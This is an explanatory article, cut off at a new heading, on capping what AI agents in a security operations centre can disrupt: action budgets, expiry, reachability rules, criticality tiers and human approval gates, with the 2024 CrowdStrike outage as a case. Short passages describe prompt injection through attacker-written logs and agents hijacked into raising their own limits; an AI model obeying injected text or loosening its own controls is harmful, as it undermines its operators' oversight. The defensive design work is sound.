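# Blast-radius limits and segregation of duties for AI agents in security operations

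## How a security operations centre contains an attack, and where an AI agent comes in

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Much of the response consists of containment actions, such as taking an infected laptop off the network, disabling a stolen account or blocking an address. Software has carried out some of these actions for years. A newer option is an AI agent, a language model that plans steps and calls tools. In a SOC, it can read the alerts, work out what has probably happened, and then propose a containment action or carry one out.

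Containment stops legitimate work along with the attack. An agent that acts on the wrong machine causes an outage, but waiting may give the attacker time to reach more machines. Organisations limit such agents in two main ways. Blast-radius limits cap how much an action, or a series of actions, can disrupt if it is wrong. Segregation of duties splits a sensitive task so that no single person or program can complete it. Both are hard to understand without knowing what the actions do to a machine or an account, and how a person reverses them.

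### One alert, from detection to recovery

A hypothetical manufacturer has 2,000 laptops, a payroll server, two domain controllers (the servers that check sign-ins for its Windows network) and a workstation that controls plant machinery. At 02:10 one laptop shows signs of credential theft. The laptop user's account then signs in to the payroll server and one of the domain controllers. The SOC's AI agent reads the records and proposes isolating all three machines (cutting them off from the network).

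The first sign comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. EDR runs on endpoints, which are laptops, servers and other machines connected to the network. It records what programs do there, raises alerts and can carry out response commands. Other tools watch the traffic between machines. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), a survey, names Snort, Suricata and Zeek. Snort and Suricata look for signatures of known attacks by default, and Zeek can also flag departures from normal behaviour.

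These logs and event records, the SOC's telemetry, go into a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The SIEM converts records from different sources to a common format and uses rules to link them. In the example, it links the laptop's alert to the two sign-ins, neither of which would seem significant alone.

The next step is triage, the sorting of alerts. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe staff organised in tiers, which are unrelated to the tiers that label critical machines. Tier 1 analysts, often junior, check an alert against threat intelligence, known weaknesses and the importance of the machine, then dismiss it or pass it up. Tier 2 analysts investigate in depth, Tier 3 analysts handle major incidents, and Tier 4 manages the centre. Alerts arrive faster than people can read them, and most turn out to be harmless, so analysts miss real attacks. This overload is the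 main reason SOCs want language models.

Someone investigating the 02:10 alert would want to know which program accessed the stored passwords, whether the payroll sign-in came from the laptop, and whether the user had a work reason to use that server. If the answers suggest an attack, the SOC contains it, removes the attacker's foothold and restores the machines.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised the current edition of its incident-response guidance, SP 800-61 Revision 3, in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). The new edition drops the detailed instructions of earlier ones because, according to NIST, the details change too often and vary too much between organisations for one static document.

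The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced a tool for planning containment step by step in *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025). The tool includes COUN7ER, a database of individual countermeasures. Under its entry on isolation, CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network (CM0065)* (2025), responders establish what a machine does and who uses it before they isolate it. Afterwards they remove the threat, restore machines in phases ordered by criticality, and monitor the restored machines for further malicious activity. An agent that proposes three isolations within minutes of an alert must also establish what each machine does and who uses it, and it can only do so from whatever records the organisation keeps.

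### What each action does, and how to undo it

Software on the machine itself enforces isolation. In Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR product, that software blocks all of the laptop's network traffic except to and from a short list of programs and destinations, including Defender's own cloud service, according to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*. This cuts off the attacker's remote control of the laptop and their route from it to other machines. It also cuts off nearly all of the user's network access, though a selective setting can leave Outlook and Teams working. CISA warns that malware already on the machine can still run automated steps that need no live contact with the attacker. Isolating a Hyper-V server, which hosts virtual machines, also cuts off every virtual machine on it. If the payroll server is one of several on such a host, isolating the host by mistake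 cuts off the others too.

To reverse an isolation, an analyst presses a release button in the Defender console, and the machine reconnects. This fails if the machine can't reach the console. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from the security company Red Canary, lists certain web-proxy settings and a VPN that carries all of the machine's traffic as common causes. Someone must then download a release script, get it onto the machine and run it there as an administrator, which is slow if the machine is a laptop in an employee's home at two in the morning. The script works on only one machine and expires after three days.

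An isolation order can also take effect long after it is issued, because Defender keeps trying for up to three days if the machine is offline. An order issued on Saturday night may isolate a laptop on Monday morning, when the user opens it, and by then the evidence behind the order may look quite different.

Microsoft also offers measures short of isolation. Analysts can "contain" a device that doesn't run Defender, which makes the machines that do run it block traffic to and from that device. On a domain controller, Defender can block selected ports and traffic directions so that the controller keeps checking sign-ins. The agent's proposal to isolate the controller is therefore the least selective of several options.

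Disabling an account changes the directory, the central record of who may sign in, but leaves the machines alone. If a company runs its own Active Directory alongside Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, Microsoft advises disabling the account in both and resetting the password twice. The second reset guards against an attacker reusing a stolen hash of the old password before the first change reaches every server. Administrators also disable the user's registered devices and cancel the user's refresh tokens, which let applications renew access without asking for a password. Any scheduled job that runs under the account will fail. To undo all this, an administrator re-enables the account and the devices and gives the user a new password.

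An attacker may still have access to cloud applications after the SOC disables the compromised account. Many of these applications rely on an access token that lasts one hour by default, and they may accept it until it expires. If the attacker obtained a token at 02:09 and the SOC disabled the account at 02:12, the token could work until 03:09. Applications that issue their own session cookies control when a session ends, and Entra ID cannot directly cancel those cookies.

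Revoking a session is a milder step because the account stays enabled, but its refresh tokens stop working. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025) includes the same one-hour caveat and treats access tokens as impossible to revoke. Microsoft describes an exception called continuous access evaluation, which lets supporting applications reject a token in near real time. A revocation can't be undone, but the user can simply sign in again. An attacker who has the password can too, so revocation alone does little against credential theft. The disruption depends mainly on how many accounts are targeted. The commands in CISA's entry revoke the tokens of every user in the organisation, but the same operation can be limited to one account.

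Blocking an address makes firewalls or endpoints refuse traffic to and from it. The block affects everything at that address, including a legitimate service that shares it with the attacker. CISA's *Identify and Block Suspicious Hosts (CM0034)* (2025) calls for an inventory of the network and a baseline of normal activity beforehand. Microsoft's containment feature shows one warning when another device is using the same address and another when the target is network equipment, such as a router that carries other devices' traffic. Removing the rule lifts the block. When a contained device changes address, the block follows it, though the update can take up to five minutes to reach the other machines.

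Stopping a process is the narrowest of the five actions because it ends one running program and leaves the rest of the machine alone. It also requires the finest judgement. CISA's *Identify and Terminate Suspicious Processes (CM0023)* (2025) lists a missing digital signature, a missing company name and a name that imitates a normal system process among the warning signs, but plenty of in-house factory software is also unsigned. A person can start the program again, but whatever it held in memory is lost, including unsaved work and possibly evidence. Malware set to restart automatically may come back.

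### Who chooses the action

A script, a playbook and an agent can all send the same isolate command. With a script, the analyst on shift makes the decision and the script saves the typing. With a fixed playbook, the decision dates from whenever someone wrote the rule: if this kind of alert arrives, take these steps. SOCs run such playbooks on security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms. (CISA also uses the word for a written plan of countermeasures, as CISA's user guide explains.)

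Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender For Endpoint* documents a small playbook of this kind. The playbook takes a device ID, host name or address, along with an isolation type (full by default), and issues the isolation command. The decision to isolate the device must come from a person or from a larger playbook that calls this one.

An agent makes that judgement during the incident. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop: the model observes the current state, selects an action, executes it with a tool, reasons about the result and decides what to do next. In the 02:10 case, the agent might start from the laptop alert, query the SIEM for the account's other activity, find the two sign-ins, look up both servers and decide to isolate all three machines. It can do this without a prewritten rule that specifies those machines.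 This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, since attacks rarely unfold as a playbook's author expected, but it also means that nobody reviewed this particular response in advance.

An agent's permissions determine whether it can only recommend an action or also execute it. An agent that recommends can read telemetry and write a proposal, which an analyst then carries out or discards. An agent that executes can also call the tool that isolates the machine. The model and its reasoning may be identical in both cases, but an error that would only produce a bad proposal from the first agent could lead the second to take a payroll server offline.

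### How far agents may act in 2026

At least one vendor, Elastic, which sells SIEM and endpoint security software, offers agents that can carry out containment actions. According to Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC*, agents can isolate a host once they meet confidence thresholds set by the customer, and an analyst can review or intervene first. The agent reasons and a fixed workflow performs the action, so the product combines an agent with something close to a playbook. Customers also decide which tools and permissions the agent gets.

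This is a marketing page, so it is good evidence of what the product allows but not of what customers switch on. Elastic's demonstration is more cautious than its feature list. The agent investigates a suspicious download, confirms that it is malicious, opens a case and emails the people concerned, but it does not isolate anything. Elsewhere on the page, Elastic recommends human approval for high-impact actions.

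Automatic isolation does not depend on a language-model agent, and Microsoft's automatic attack disruption already isolates workstations without waiting for an analyst.

Research systems are similarly uneven. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026. In 88% of them, the language model both plans and acts. Only 13% include a guardrail or policy layer that constrains the agent, and 4% include checkpoints at which a human decides. The reviewers conclude that the field has built agents that can act before building agents with bounded authority. These percentages are weak evidence about deployed products, because the sample also covers penetration testing, code repair and other work outside the SOC, and a laboratory prototype needs an approval step less than a live system does. In Cognitive SOC, one of the SOC systems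 in the review, agents sort an alert, gather evidence and write an incident narrative with citations for an analyst to read, but they take no containment action.

Some products can execute actions, and researchers build agents that act, but neither source reports how many SOCs let an agent isolate machines unattended.

### Where wrong actions come from

The agent's proposal at 02:10 could be wrong for three quite different reasons.

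One risk is mistaken inference, where the agent draws the wrong conclusion from accurate records. Domain controllers check sign-ins for the whole network, so their logs fill up with entries about ordinary users. An agent could mistake one of these entries for a logon to the controller itself and propose isolating a machine that the attacker never touched. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classes such errors as threats from within the agent, alongside failures of perception and poor decisions.

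Attackers can also manipulate telemetry, because they choose some of what the logs record, including file names, account names and the commands they run. This lets them make a clean machine look compromised or a compromised one look normal. They can plant text that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. Xu and colleagues attribute this weakness to a failure to separate instructions from the data the model is supposed to examine. A SOC agent is particularly exposed because a large part of its job is reading material that attackers have written.

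The last is out-of-date records of assets or maintenance. Even when the telemetry is genuine and the reasoning sound, the agent can act on the wrong target because a supporting record no longer matches the network. A more capable model would not fix this. For example, the laptop's user may have moved to the IT department last month and be doing scheduled work on both servers tonight, while the staff list still has him in sales and nobody entered the work in the maintenance calendar. Or the inventory may still list the payroll server at an address that now belongs to the plant control workstation. The agent would then be right about the payroll server, but its order to block that address would stop the plant.

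## Blast radius: what a containment action can disrupt, and how to cap it

The agent's proposal at 02:10 lists three machines, but many more depend on them. The blast radius of a containment action is everything it can disrupt if it is wrong, including services on machines it never touches. For a sequence of actions, the blast radius is everything they can disrupt together, which may be far more than the total for each action taken alone. If the agent isolates one of the manufacturer's two domain controllers, the other can still check sign-ins, but isolating both stops sign-ins across the company.

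### Three uses of one phrase

Security teams often use "blast radius" to mean what an attacker can reach from a compromised machine or account. In the example, that is the laptop, the payroll server and perhaps everything the domain controller manages. Containment is supposed to reduce what the attacker can reach.

Writers on AI agents often use "blast radius" to mean what an attacker could do by hijacking the agent. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, advises organisations to assume that prompt injection will eventually succeed and to limit the damage with controls outside the model. These include keeping passwords and keys away from the agent and restricting which outside addresses it can contact.

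A containment action can look correct and still break something. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* gives a hypothetical case. After an alert about suspicious activity on an administrator's account, an agent disables the account, cancels its sessions and quarantines two endpoints. But the account belongs to a program that connects two revenue-critical systems, so the response causes an outage. Nobody hijacked the agent, and hiding its passwords from it would not have prevented the outage, because it used a permission it was meant to have.

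OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, distinguishes an agent's reachable surface from its effective blast radius. The reachable surface is the systems and data the agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the organisation's controls are working. If the manufacturer's agent has permission to isolate any endpoint, its reachable surface includes all 2,000 laptops, the payroll server, both domain controllers and the plant control workstation. If a check outside the model then allows it to isolate only laptops, and no more than ten an hour, the reachable surface stays the same but the effective blast radius shrinks.

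OpenAI adds the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. An hourly budget of ten laptops caps this effect at ten only if a person must approve each refill. Otherwise, the agent can isolate 240 laptops in a day.

### A rough measure

A simple score makes it easier to compare actions. For each service that an action would disrupt, multiply the service's importance by the time it can be expected to be out of use, then add the results:

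blast radius = sum over affected services of (importance per hour × expected hours out of service)

The company sets the importance figures. "Expected" hours are the length of an outage multiplied by its probability, so a 10% risk of a three-hour outage counts as 0.3 hours. The figures below are invented for the 02:10 case, assuming a wrongly isolated server is back online after three hours and a laptop after six.

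| Machine isolated | Service disrupted | Importance per hour | Expected hours out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | One user's work | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Payroll server | Payroll | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Payroll server | Factory time clocks, which look up staff on that server | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| One domain controller | Company-wide sign-in, if the other controller also fails (10% chance) | 500 | 0.3 | 150 |
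| One domain controller | Plant control workstation, whose software checks operators only against this controller | 200 | 3 | 600 |

The total is 906. About three-quarters of it comes from the time clocks and the plant workstation, which the agent never targeted, and almost none comes from the laptop where the attack began.

A check on a sequence of actions has to score the state of the network after all of them, because adding up the scores for single actions can understate or overstate the disruption. Isolating either domain controller scores 150 points for the risk to company-wide sign-in. Isolating both scores 1,500 rather than 300, because sign-in is then out for the full three hours. If the agent isolates the payroll server and then the host that server runs on, adding the two scores counts the same payroll outage twice.

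The measure ignores timing, although an hour without payroll matters far more on payday than in the middle of the month. More seriously, it depends on complete records. The largest entry in the table scores 906 only because somebody recorded that the plant software relies on one particular controller. Without that record the score would be 306, but the containment action would still stop the plant. Organisations therefore also need caps that work when the map of dependencies is wrong.

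### Reversibility and duration

The score covers how long an outage lasts, but not whether anyone can reverse the action. Reversibility is quite often a poor guide to duration. Revoking a session is irreversible but may disrupt the user for only a minute. If an analyst doesn't notice that a host was isolated by mistake, the isolation may last all weekend, even though it is reversible.

Releasing an isolated machine may also take time, because the machine stays cut off until its Defender software next checks in with Microsoft's service, according to Red Canary. Even an immediate reconnection does not undo a missed shipment or a spoiled production run.

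Security Boulevard recommends that SOCs begin with reversible actions and require explicit approval for those that are hard to undo, such as deleting accounts or purging data. It also warns that automated clean-up can overwrite evidence that investigators need. That loss is permanent even if every service returns within minutes, and an outage score would not include it. A sensible policy would therefore allow an action without approval only if there is a tested way to reverse it and the expected outage is short.

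### Caps on number and speed

Microsoft says its automatic isolation acts only on verdicts that it holds to 99% precision, so about one isolation in a hundred would hit a machine that was not compromised. Even if the vendor's own figure is accurate, it does not limit how many machines could be wrongly isolated at once, because errors with a shared cause tend to occur together. Mike Dickin described such a case in May 2020, in a reply to Goldshtein (2019), *Automate Windows Defender ATP response action*, on Microsoft's user forum. An oversensitive detection rule produced about 100 false alerts, and his automated workflow isolated about 80 machines. His team released them one at a time, and some of the releases apparently failed because the machines were offline.

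An action budget would have stopped that run early. It caps how many disruptive actions an agent may take in a given period, and a gate between the agent and the isolation tool enforces it. When the agent requests an isolation, the gate counts those it has already allowed. If the count is below the limit, the gate records the new machine and passes on the command. If not, it holds the command and alerts a person. All agents must share one counter, and the gate must record each action before sending it. Otherwise, with a limit of ten, two requests could both be checked against a count of nine and both go through, making eleven isolations. Agent-Lock, a system that checks agents' actions, implements action budgets.

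A sliding window enforces an hourly limit more strictly than a counter that resets every hour. With a resetting counter and a limit of ten, the agent can isolate ten laptops at 02:59 and ten more at 03:01, after the reset at 03:00, which is twice the limit in two minutes. With a sliding window, the gate stores the time of every isolation and, at each new request, counts those from the previous 60 minutes. At 03:01 it counts the ten from 02:59 and rejects the request. The agent must wait until 03:59, and no 60-minute period can contain more than ten isolations.

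A budget in points would distinguish between a laptop and a domain controller, which a limit on the number of machines treats alike. With the scores above, a budget of 60 points an hour allows the same ten laptops but blocks the payroll server, at 150, and the domain controller, at 750. The points are only as reliable as the importance figures used to calculate them, which is one reason organisations label their assets by criticality.

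A cooldown sets a minimum wait between actions. A six-minute cooldown stretches ten isolations from seconds to 54 minutes, which gives people time to notice that something has gone wrong. At 02:10, hardly anyone is at a desk to notice that a laptop has lost its connection, so a night-time cooldown needs automatic checks during the wait, such as whether the payroll server still responds and whether failed sign-ins have jumped.

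A cooldown on each machine stops loops in which an agent isolates a laptop, a playbook releases it because it looks clean, and the agent isolates it again. OpenAI lists runaway or cascading execution among the failures that companies should test for, and calls for enforceable limits on it.

Staging means acting on a few machines before the rest. Suppose a new detection rule flags 100 laptops. The agent isolates three and waits 15 minutes while the SOC, or another tool, checks whether they contain malware and whether any service has failed. If the malware is confirmed and no service has failed, the agent isolates 20 more, then the rest. The check has to use evidence other than the rule that raised the alerts, because checking with the same rule would repeat any mistake in it. The first three laptops should also differ from one another, since isolating three from the same sales office shows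 little about what isolation would disrupt in the factory.

Software companies release updates this way, but delaying an update usually does less harm than delaying containment. While the agent waits, 97 laptops that may be infected stay on the network. An attacker who sees three laptops disappear may also act faster.

### Isolations that expire

Hourly budgets limit how fast an agent can isolate machines, but not how many can be isolated at the same time. Under a limit of ten an hour, an agent that starts at 22:00 can take 100 laptops offline by 08:00.

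Automatic expiry caps that number. Each machine reconnects at a set time unless someone extends its isolation. The maximum number isolated at one time is roughly the hourly limit multiplied by the lifetime in hours. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*, which documents an automation from another security vendor, gives a default of one day for isolations that run without an administrator's approval. With that default and a limit of ten an hour, up to 240 laptops could be offline together, or 12% of the manufacturer's fleet. A four-hour expiry would reduce that to 40. Microsoft also automatically releases isolated workstations, to prevent what it calls prolonged business impact.

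Expiry can end an isolation that is still needed. A laptop that reconnects after four hours with the malware still on it gives the attacker a second chance. Before the isolation ends, the system should warn an analyst and show what has changed since it began, so that someone can extend it. A short expiry is therefore safest where people reliably read the queue.

Expiry also has to work on a disconnected machine. If a laptop can only be released by a cloud service it cannot reach, the laptop stays isolated after the end time.

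Isolation orders waiting for offline machines need their own expiry time. At ten an hour, an agent could issue 480 orders over a 48-hour weekend. Because Defender retries for three days, many of those orders could take effect within minutes of each other on Monday morning, taking a large part of the company offline even though the agent stayed within its budget. If each order expires after an hour, the agent has to check the evidence again before it isolates a laptop that has just come online.

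### Services that must stay reachable

Some disruptions remove the means of correcting a mistake. If the agent cuts the link to the monitoring tools, analysts can't see what happened. If it stops sign-ins, they may be unable to log on and reverse it. A reachability rule forbids any action that would make these services unavailable. Before an isolation, the gate works out which connections would remain. If a required connection would be missing, the gate refuses the action or substitutes a narrower one. For a sequence of actions, it must check whether at least one working domain controller would be left.

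Defender has some of this built in. Microsoft explains that it keeps its own link open and extends the selective blocking used for domain controllers to DNS and DHCP servers. DNS servers translate names into network addresses and DHCP servers assign addresses to machines, so losing either can look like a failure of the whole network. Customers can also add exceptions. Microsoft's *Isolation exclusions* describes how to keep chosen processes, addresses or services available, for example to repair a machine remotely.

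Every exception also leaves a path that an attacker might use. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, an independent analysis from trackr.live that quotes Microsoft's documentation, points out that exceptions written for manual isolation now also apply to automatic isolation. A broad list that an analyst wrote for occasional use can therefore weaken every automatic isolation.

Count limits need a reachability rule beside them. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, examines whether an attacker could provoke automated defences into locking out the organisation they protect. In Enriquez's small test network, Defender's automated response disabled every user account, including the domain administrator's, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).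 A limit of ten disabled accounts would have saved some of the others, but not necessarily the administrator's. A rule that at least one administrator must always be able to sign in would have protected the account that people need to restore the rest.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, CSO Online reported. The company advises customers to leave the feature on and exclude selected users and devices, because switching it off gives attackers more time. One small laboratory test can't establish how often this attack would happen in a real company, but it does show that high confidence in a detection doesn't limit the harm that follows, because the attacker deliberately produces that confidence.

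### Two hundred infected laptops

Now suppose the agent is right, and malware has infected 200 of the manufacturer's laptops. The budget is ten isolations an hour. If the agent isolates one laptop every six minutes from 02:10, the last goes offline shortly after 22:00, about 20 hours later. The average infected laptop stays connected for about ten hours, which adds up to nearly 2,000 laptop-hours in which the malware can steal data or spread. If it infects more than ten new laptops an hour, the number of infected laptops still online grows despite the isolations.

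A higher permanent limit would solve this case but recreate the problem the budget was meant to prevent. A limit of 200 an hour would have allowed all of Dickin's false isolations.

One solution is to let a person raise the budget for this incident. The gate should page the analyst on call when the agent has used perhaps seven of its ten isolations, since waiting for the tenth wastes time. The analyst sees the list of laptops, the evidence and the likely disruption, and can then allow up to 200 isolations, for laptops only, over the next hour, after which the larger budget lapses. If the analyst answers within 20 minutes, the agent can isolate the remaining machines almost at once. The agent must not be able to raise the limit itself, because a mistaken or hijacked agent could then raise it too.

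Another option is to expand the budget as results are confirmed. The agent isolates ten laptops, and if a separate check confirms that they are infected, it can isolate 20 more, then 40, then 80, then the remaining 50, with a check before each new group. If the first ten are clean, it stops. With 15 minutes for each check, the agent reaches the last group after one hour, compared with most of a day under the fixed limit. This is staging with larger steps, and it depends on a check that gives a reliable answer in 15 minutes, which a SOC may not have at night.

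The agent may also be able to stop the spread without touching 200 machines. If the malware spreads through one stolen account, the agent can disable that account. If the malware is controlled from a single server, the agent can block that server's address. Either step uses only one action. The laptops remain infected, but the SOC gains time to isolate them. A simple count of actions is misleading here, because disabling one account can cause more disruption than isolating ten laptops.

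The manufacturer still has to decide beforehand whether the agent should proceed or wait if the analyst doesn't answer, and either choice can be expensive. OpenAI recommends limiting automated response to well-bounded actions that the organisation has approved in advance, and leaving material or ambiguous incidents to people. Isolating one laptop meets that limit, but isolating 200 is surely material, even though the agent is only repeating a routine action.

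### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update to a security tool crashed Windows machines around the world, with no AI agent or attacker involved. The tool was Falcon, an EDR product from the security company CrowdStrike. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new detection rules to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC, and machines that received them began to crash. The company withdrew the rules at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

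CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch between the 21 fields in rules of this type and the 20 values that the software on each machine supplied to compare with them. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked for the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific match there, so the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. A validation program had checked the rule beforehand but missed the error because it was also written to expect 21 values.

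Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That averages about 109,000 devices a minute over the 78 minutes before the update was withdrawn. Channel Dive put the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. The blast radius was very large despite the small share of machines affected, because so many of them ran airlines, hospitals and banks.

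Withdrawing the rules protected machines that connected later, but it couldn't repair those that had already crashed and would not start. The number of connected Windows machines didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software itself in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these stages because the company designed them for a quick response to new threats. Advocates of unattended containment make a similar case for speed. CrowdStrike also relied on its record with four earlier rules of this type, which had caused no trouble, but none of them had used the last field, so their success was no evidence about a rule that did. If an agent has correctly isolated a hundred laptops, that is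 similarly weak evidence about the first server it isolates.

Staging would have limited the damage most. The fault appeared the next time Windows reported the kind of activity the rule examined, so a small first group would probably have crashed quickly enough to stop the release. That group would have had to be very small, as even 1% of the affected machines is 85,000. A sliding budget of 10,000 machines an hour would have kept the total to 20,000 before the withdrawal. Automatic expiry would have done little, because the crashed machines couldn't start up to remove the rule.

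CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the software check the length of the list before reading from it. The company also began releasing detection rules in stages. A new rule goes to a small test group and then to successively larger ones. After each step, CrowdStrike monitors the results and rolls the rule back if problems appear. By the following summer, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), the Falcon software could also detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the machine to a safe mode.

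*The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes Microsoft's new requirement that other security companies release updates gradually and monitor them. It also announces a way for security products to run outside the kernel, where a fault would do less damage. Channel Dive reported that this move could take years, partly because software outside the kernel is slower to see an attack and easier for malware to disable. Microsoft has also built a tool that downloads repairs to machines that can't start, but administrators must enable it in the business editions of Windows.

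CrowdStrike's customers can now keep their machines on a particular version of the detection rules. They can also set different update schedules for test systems, workstations and mission-critical infrastructure, so a faulty rule does not have to reach all of them at once.

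## Asset criticality: which machines and accounts an agent may act on

A limit of ten isolations an hour would still let the agent take both the manufacturer's domain controllers offline in its first minute. To prevent that, the limits have to depend on which machine the agent acts on. An asset criticality tier labels a machine or account by how much an organisation depends on it, with Tier 0 as the most critical. The manufacturer might put its domain controllers and administrators' accounts in Tier 0, the payroll server in Tier 1, and ordinary laptops and staff accounts in Tier 2.

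### How an asset gets its tier

Software usually makes the initial estimate of a machine's criticality. Microsoft's *Overview of critical asset management* describes a classifier that infers a machine's role from its behaviour and assigns a criticality level based on that role. People approve the low-confidence classifications. They can also tag machines by hand, use an asset database such as ServiceNow's, or write a query that marks every device whose name matches a pattern. Trend Micro re-evaluates its levels daily and lets customers override them.

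These classifiers recognise common roles, but not what business a particular company is in. Microsoft's list of default levels rates domain controllers very high, Hyper-V servers high, backup servers medium and DNS servers low. The list has no entry for payroll or plant machinery, so someone at the manufacturer has to add both.

The SOC is poorly placed to set criticality tiers alone. An analyst can see that the payroll server has many connections, but not that the factory time clocks stop without it. The payroll manager knows this, and also knows when payday is. In a workable split, the manager of each service sets its tier and the SOC keeps the record, with a name and a review date on every entry. Similarly, trackr.live says that the business has to agree on the list of machines that automation must never isolate, and that the hardest part of the work is political.

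When the agent asks to isolate a machine, the policy gate (a deterministic check outside the model) first converts the name or address in the request to a permanent device ID, because addresses move between machines. It then reads the machine's criticality tier from the inventory, checks how old the entry is, and looks for other machines that depend on this one. If two records disagree, it uses the stricter tier. The agent must not supply the tier or be able to edit it, since a hijacked agent could describe a domain controller as a laptop.

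Attackers can exploit some labelling rules too. If every device with "PLANT" in its name counts as critical, an attacker can protect a machine from containment by connecting it under such a name. Microsoft gives certain Azure virtual machines a high criticality rating while a highly critical user is signed in to them, which makes sense for ranking alerts. But if a gate uses that rating, an attacker who signs in with a stolen administrator account could raise the machine's tier and delay its containment. The gate should use the tier that applied before the incident began.

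### What the tier measures

An asset's tier measures how much depends on it, so a domain controller with no known vulnerabilities is still Tier 0. Companies need to know both an asset's tier and its vulnerabilities to decide what to repair first. Microsoft points out that a moderate vulnerability on a high-value machine may be a greater risk than a severe one elsewhere. Alert severity is separate from both because it describes the current evidence of an attack, which is why the laptop at 02:10 can have the clearest signs of attack and the lowest tier.

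An asset's value to an attacker is harder to isolate, because vendors' labels combine it with how much the organization depends on the asset. Microsoft rates a senior marketing executive's account very high, the same as a domain controller, but disabling that account for an hour would barely disrupt the company. Microsoft rates a DNS server low, although most of the network depends on it. Trend Micro calls an asset critical if its compromise would have severe consequences, such as business interruption.

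Labels like these help a team decide what to protect first, but a gate should depend on what would stop working if the SOC itself took the asset out of service. The simplest remedy is to keep two inventory fields, one for the harm an attacker could do with the asset and one for the harm its absence would cause. The manufacturer's tiers use the second.

### A decision table for the manufacturer

The gate can then give one of four answers to each request:

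- **Execute:** the action runs at once.
- **Execute with expiry:** the action runs at once and lapses after a set time, here four hours.
- **Ask:** the action waits for a person to approve it.
- **Never:** the gate refuses even if an analyst approves, so anyone who wants the action must carry it out by another route.

| Action | Tier 2: laptops, staff accounts | Tier 1: payroll server, accounts its programs use | Tier 0: domain controllers, administrators' accounts | Plant control workstation and its accounts |
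|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a program | Execute | Ask | Ask | Never |
| Block chosen connections | Execute with expiry | Execute with expiry | Execute with expiry | Ask |
| Disable an account | Execute with expiry | Ask | Ask | Never |
| Isolate the machine | Execute with expiry | Ask | Never | Never |

Another company could reasonably choose different entries. The agent needs approval to act on the payroll server's accounts because a program may be using them to connect two systems, as in Security Boulevard's hypothetical outage. It also needs approval to act on administrators' accounts because administrators are the people who reverse mistakes. Enriquez, whose laboratory test ended with the domain administrator locked out, calls for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges.

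At 02:10, the agent can immediately isolate the laptop and disable its user's account, both for four hours. It blocks the laptop's connections to the payroll server and asks an analyst whether to isolate that server. The gate prevents the agent from isolating the domain controller but lets it block some of the controller's connections. If the alarm is false, the company has lost one user's access for the night and the traffic on the blocked connections.

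### The domain controller

The refusal to isolate a domain controller is the entry most open to dispute. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) explains that attackers want a domain controller because it stores password hashes for every user in the domain, lets them create new administrators, and can reach much of the network. According to Microsoft, attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, in which people steer the intrusion. In more than 35% of them, the controller is the main machine that spreads the ransomware.

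The 78% figure needs some care because a later Microsoft article gives the same number for a wider category, attacks that compromise any high-value asset, such as a domain controller. Other organizations share the general concern, though. THE Journal's *Reports Point to Domain Controllers as Prime Ransomware Targets* (2025) cites a similar warning from the US National Security Agency and the Australian government.

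Isolating the domain controller by mistake carries a 750-point penalty, but an attacker who controls it could encrypt most of the company's systems. Isolating it may not stop an attacker who has already copied the password hashes, because they may still be able to sign in through the second controller. Isolating both controllers would lock out the staff who have to respond.

Partial containment eases this choice. It blocks chosen functions or connections and leaves the rest of the machine working. Laptops must be able to contact the controller to check passwords and fetch company policy files, but the controller seldom needs to open file connections to the laptops. Ransomware running on the controller would use such connections to encrypt the laptops' files. Blocking file connections from the controller to the laptops can stop this while sign-ins continue. In the example, the plant software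 could still check its operators' sign-ins, which removes 600 of the 750 points.

But the attacker is still on the controller and can read the hashes or create accounts. Microsoft describes an attack on a small or medium-sized manufacturer where this mattered. The attackers obtained a domain administrator's account, connected to a controller, tried to weaken the antivirus settings and created two more administrator accounts. When they ran ransomware on the controller, Defender contained the first administrator's account, one of the new accounts and the device they were connecting from.

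They then signed in with the other new account and started encrypting machines across the network. Defender partially contained the controller and contained that account, which blocked the encryption on the targeted machines that ran Defender. Containing accounts one by one had left the attackers with another account to use. Partially containing the controller at the first sign of ransomware might have blocked that route for every account at once, but it would have risked disrupting a healthy controller if the detection was wrong.

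### Containment by role in Microsoft Defender

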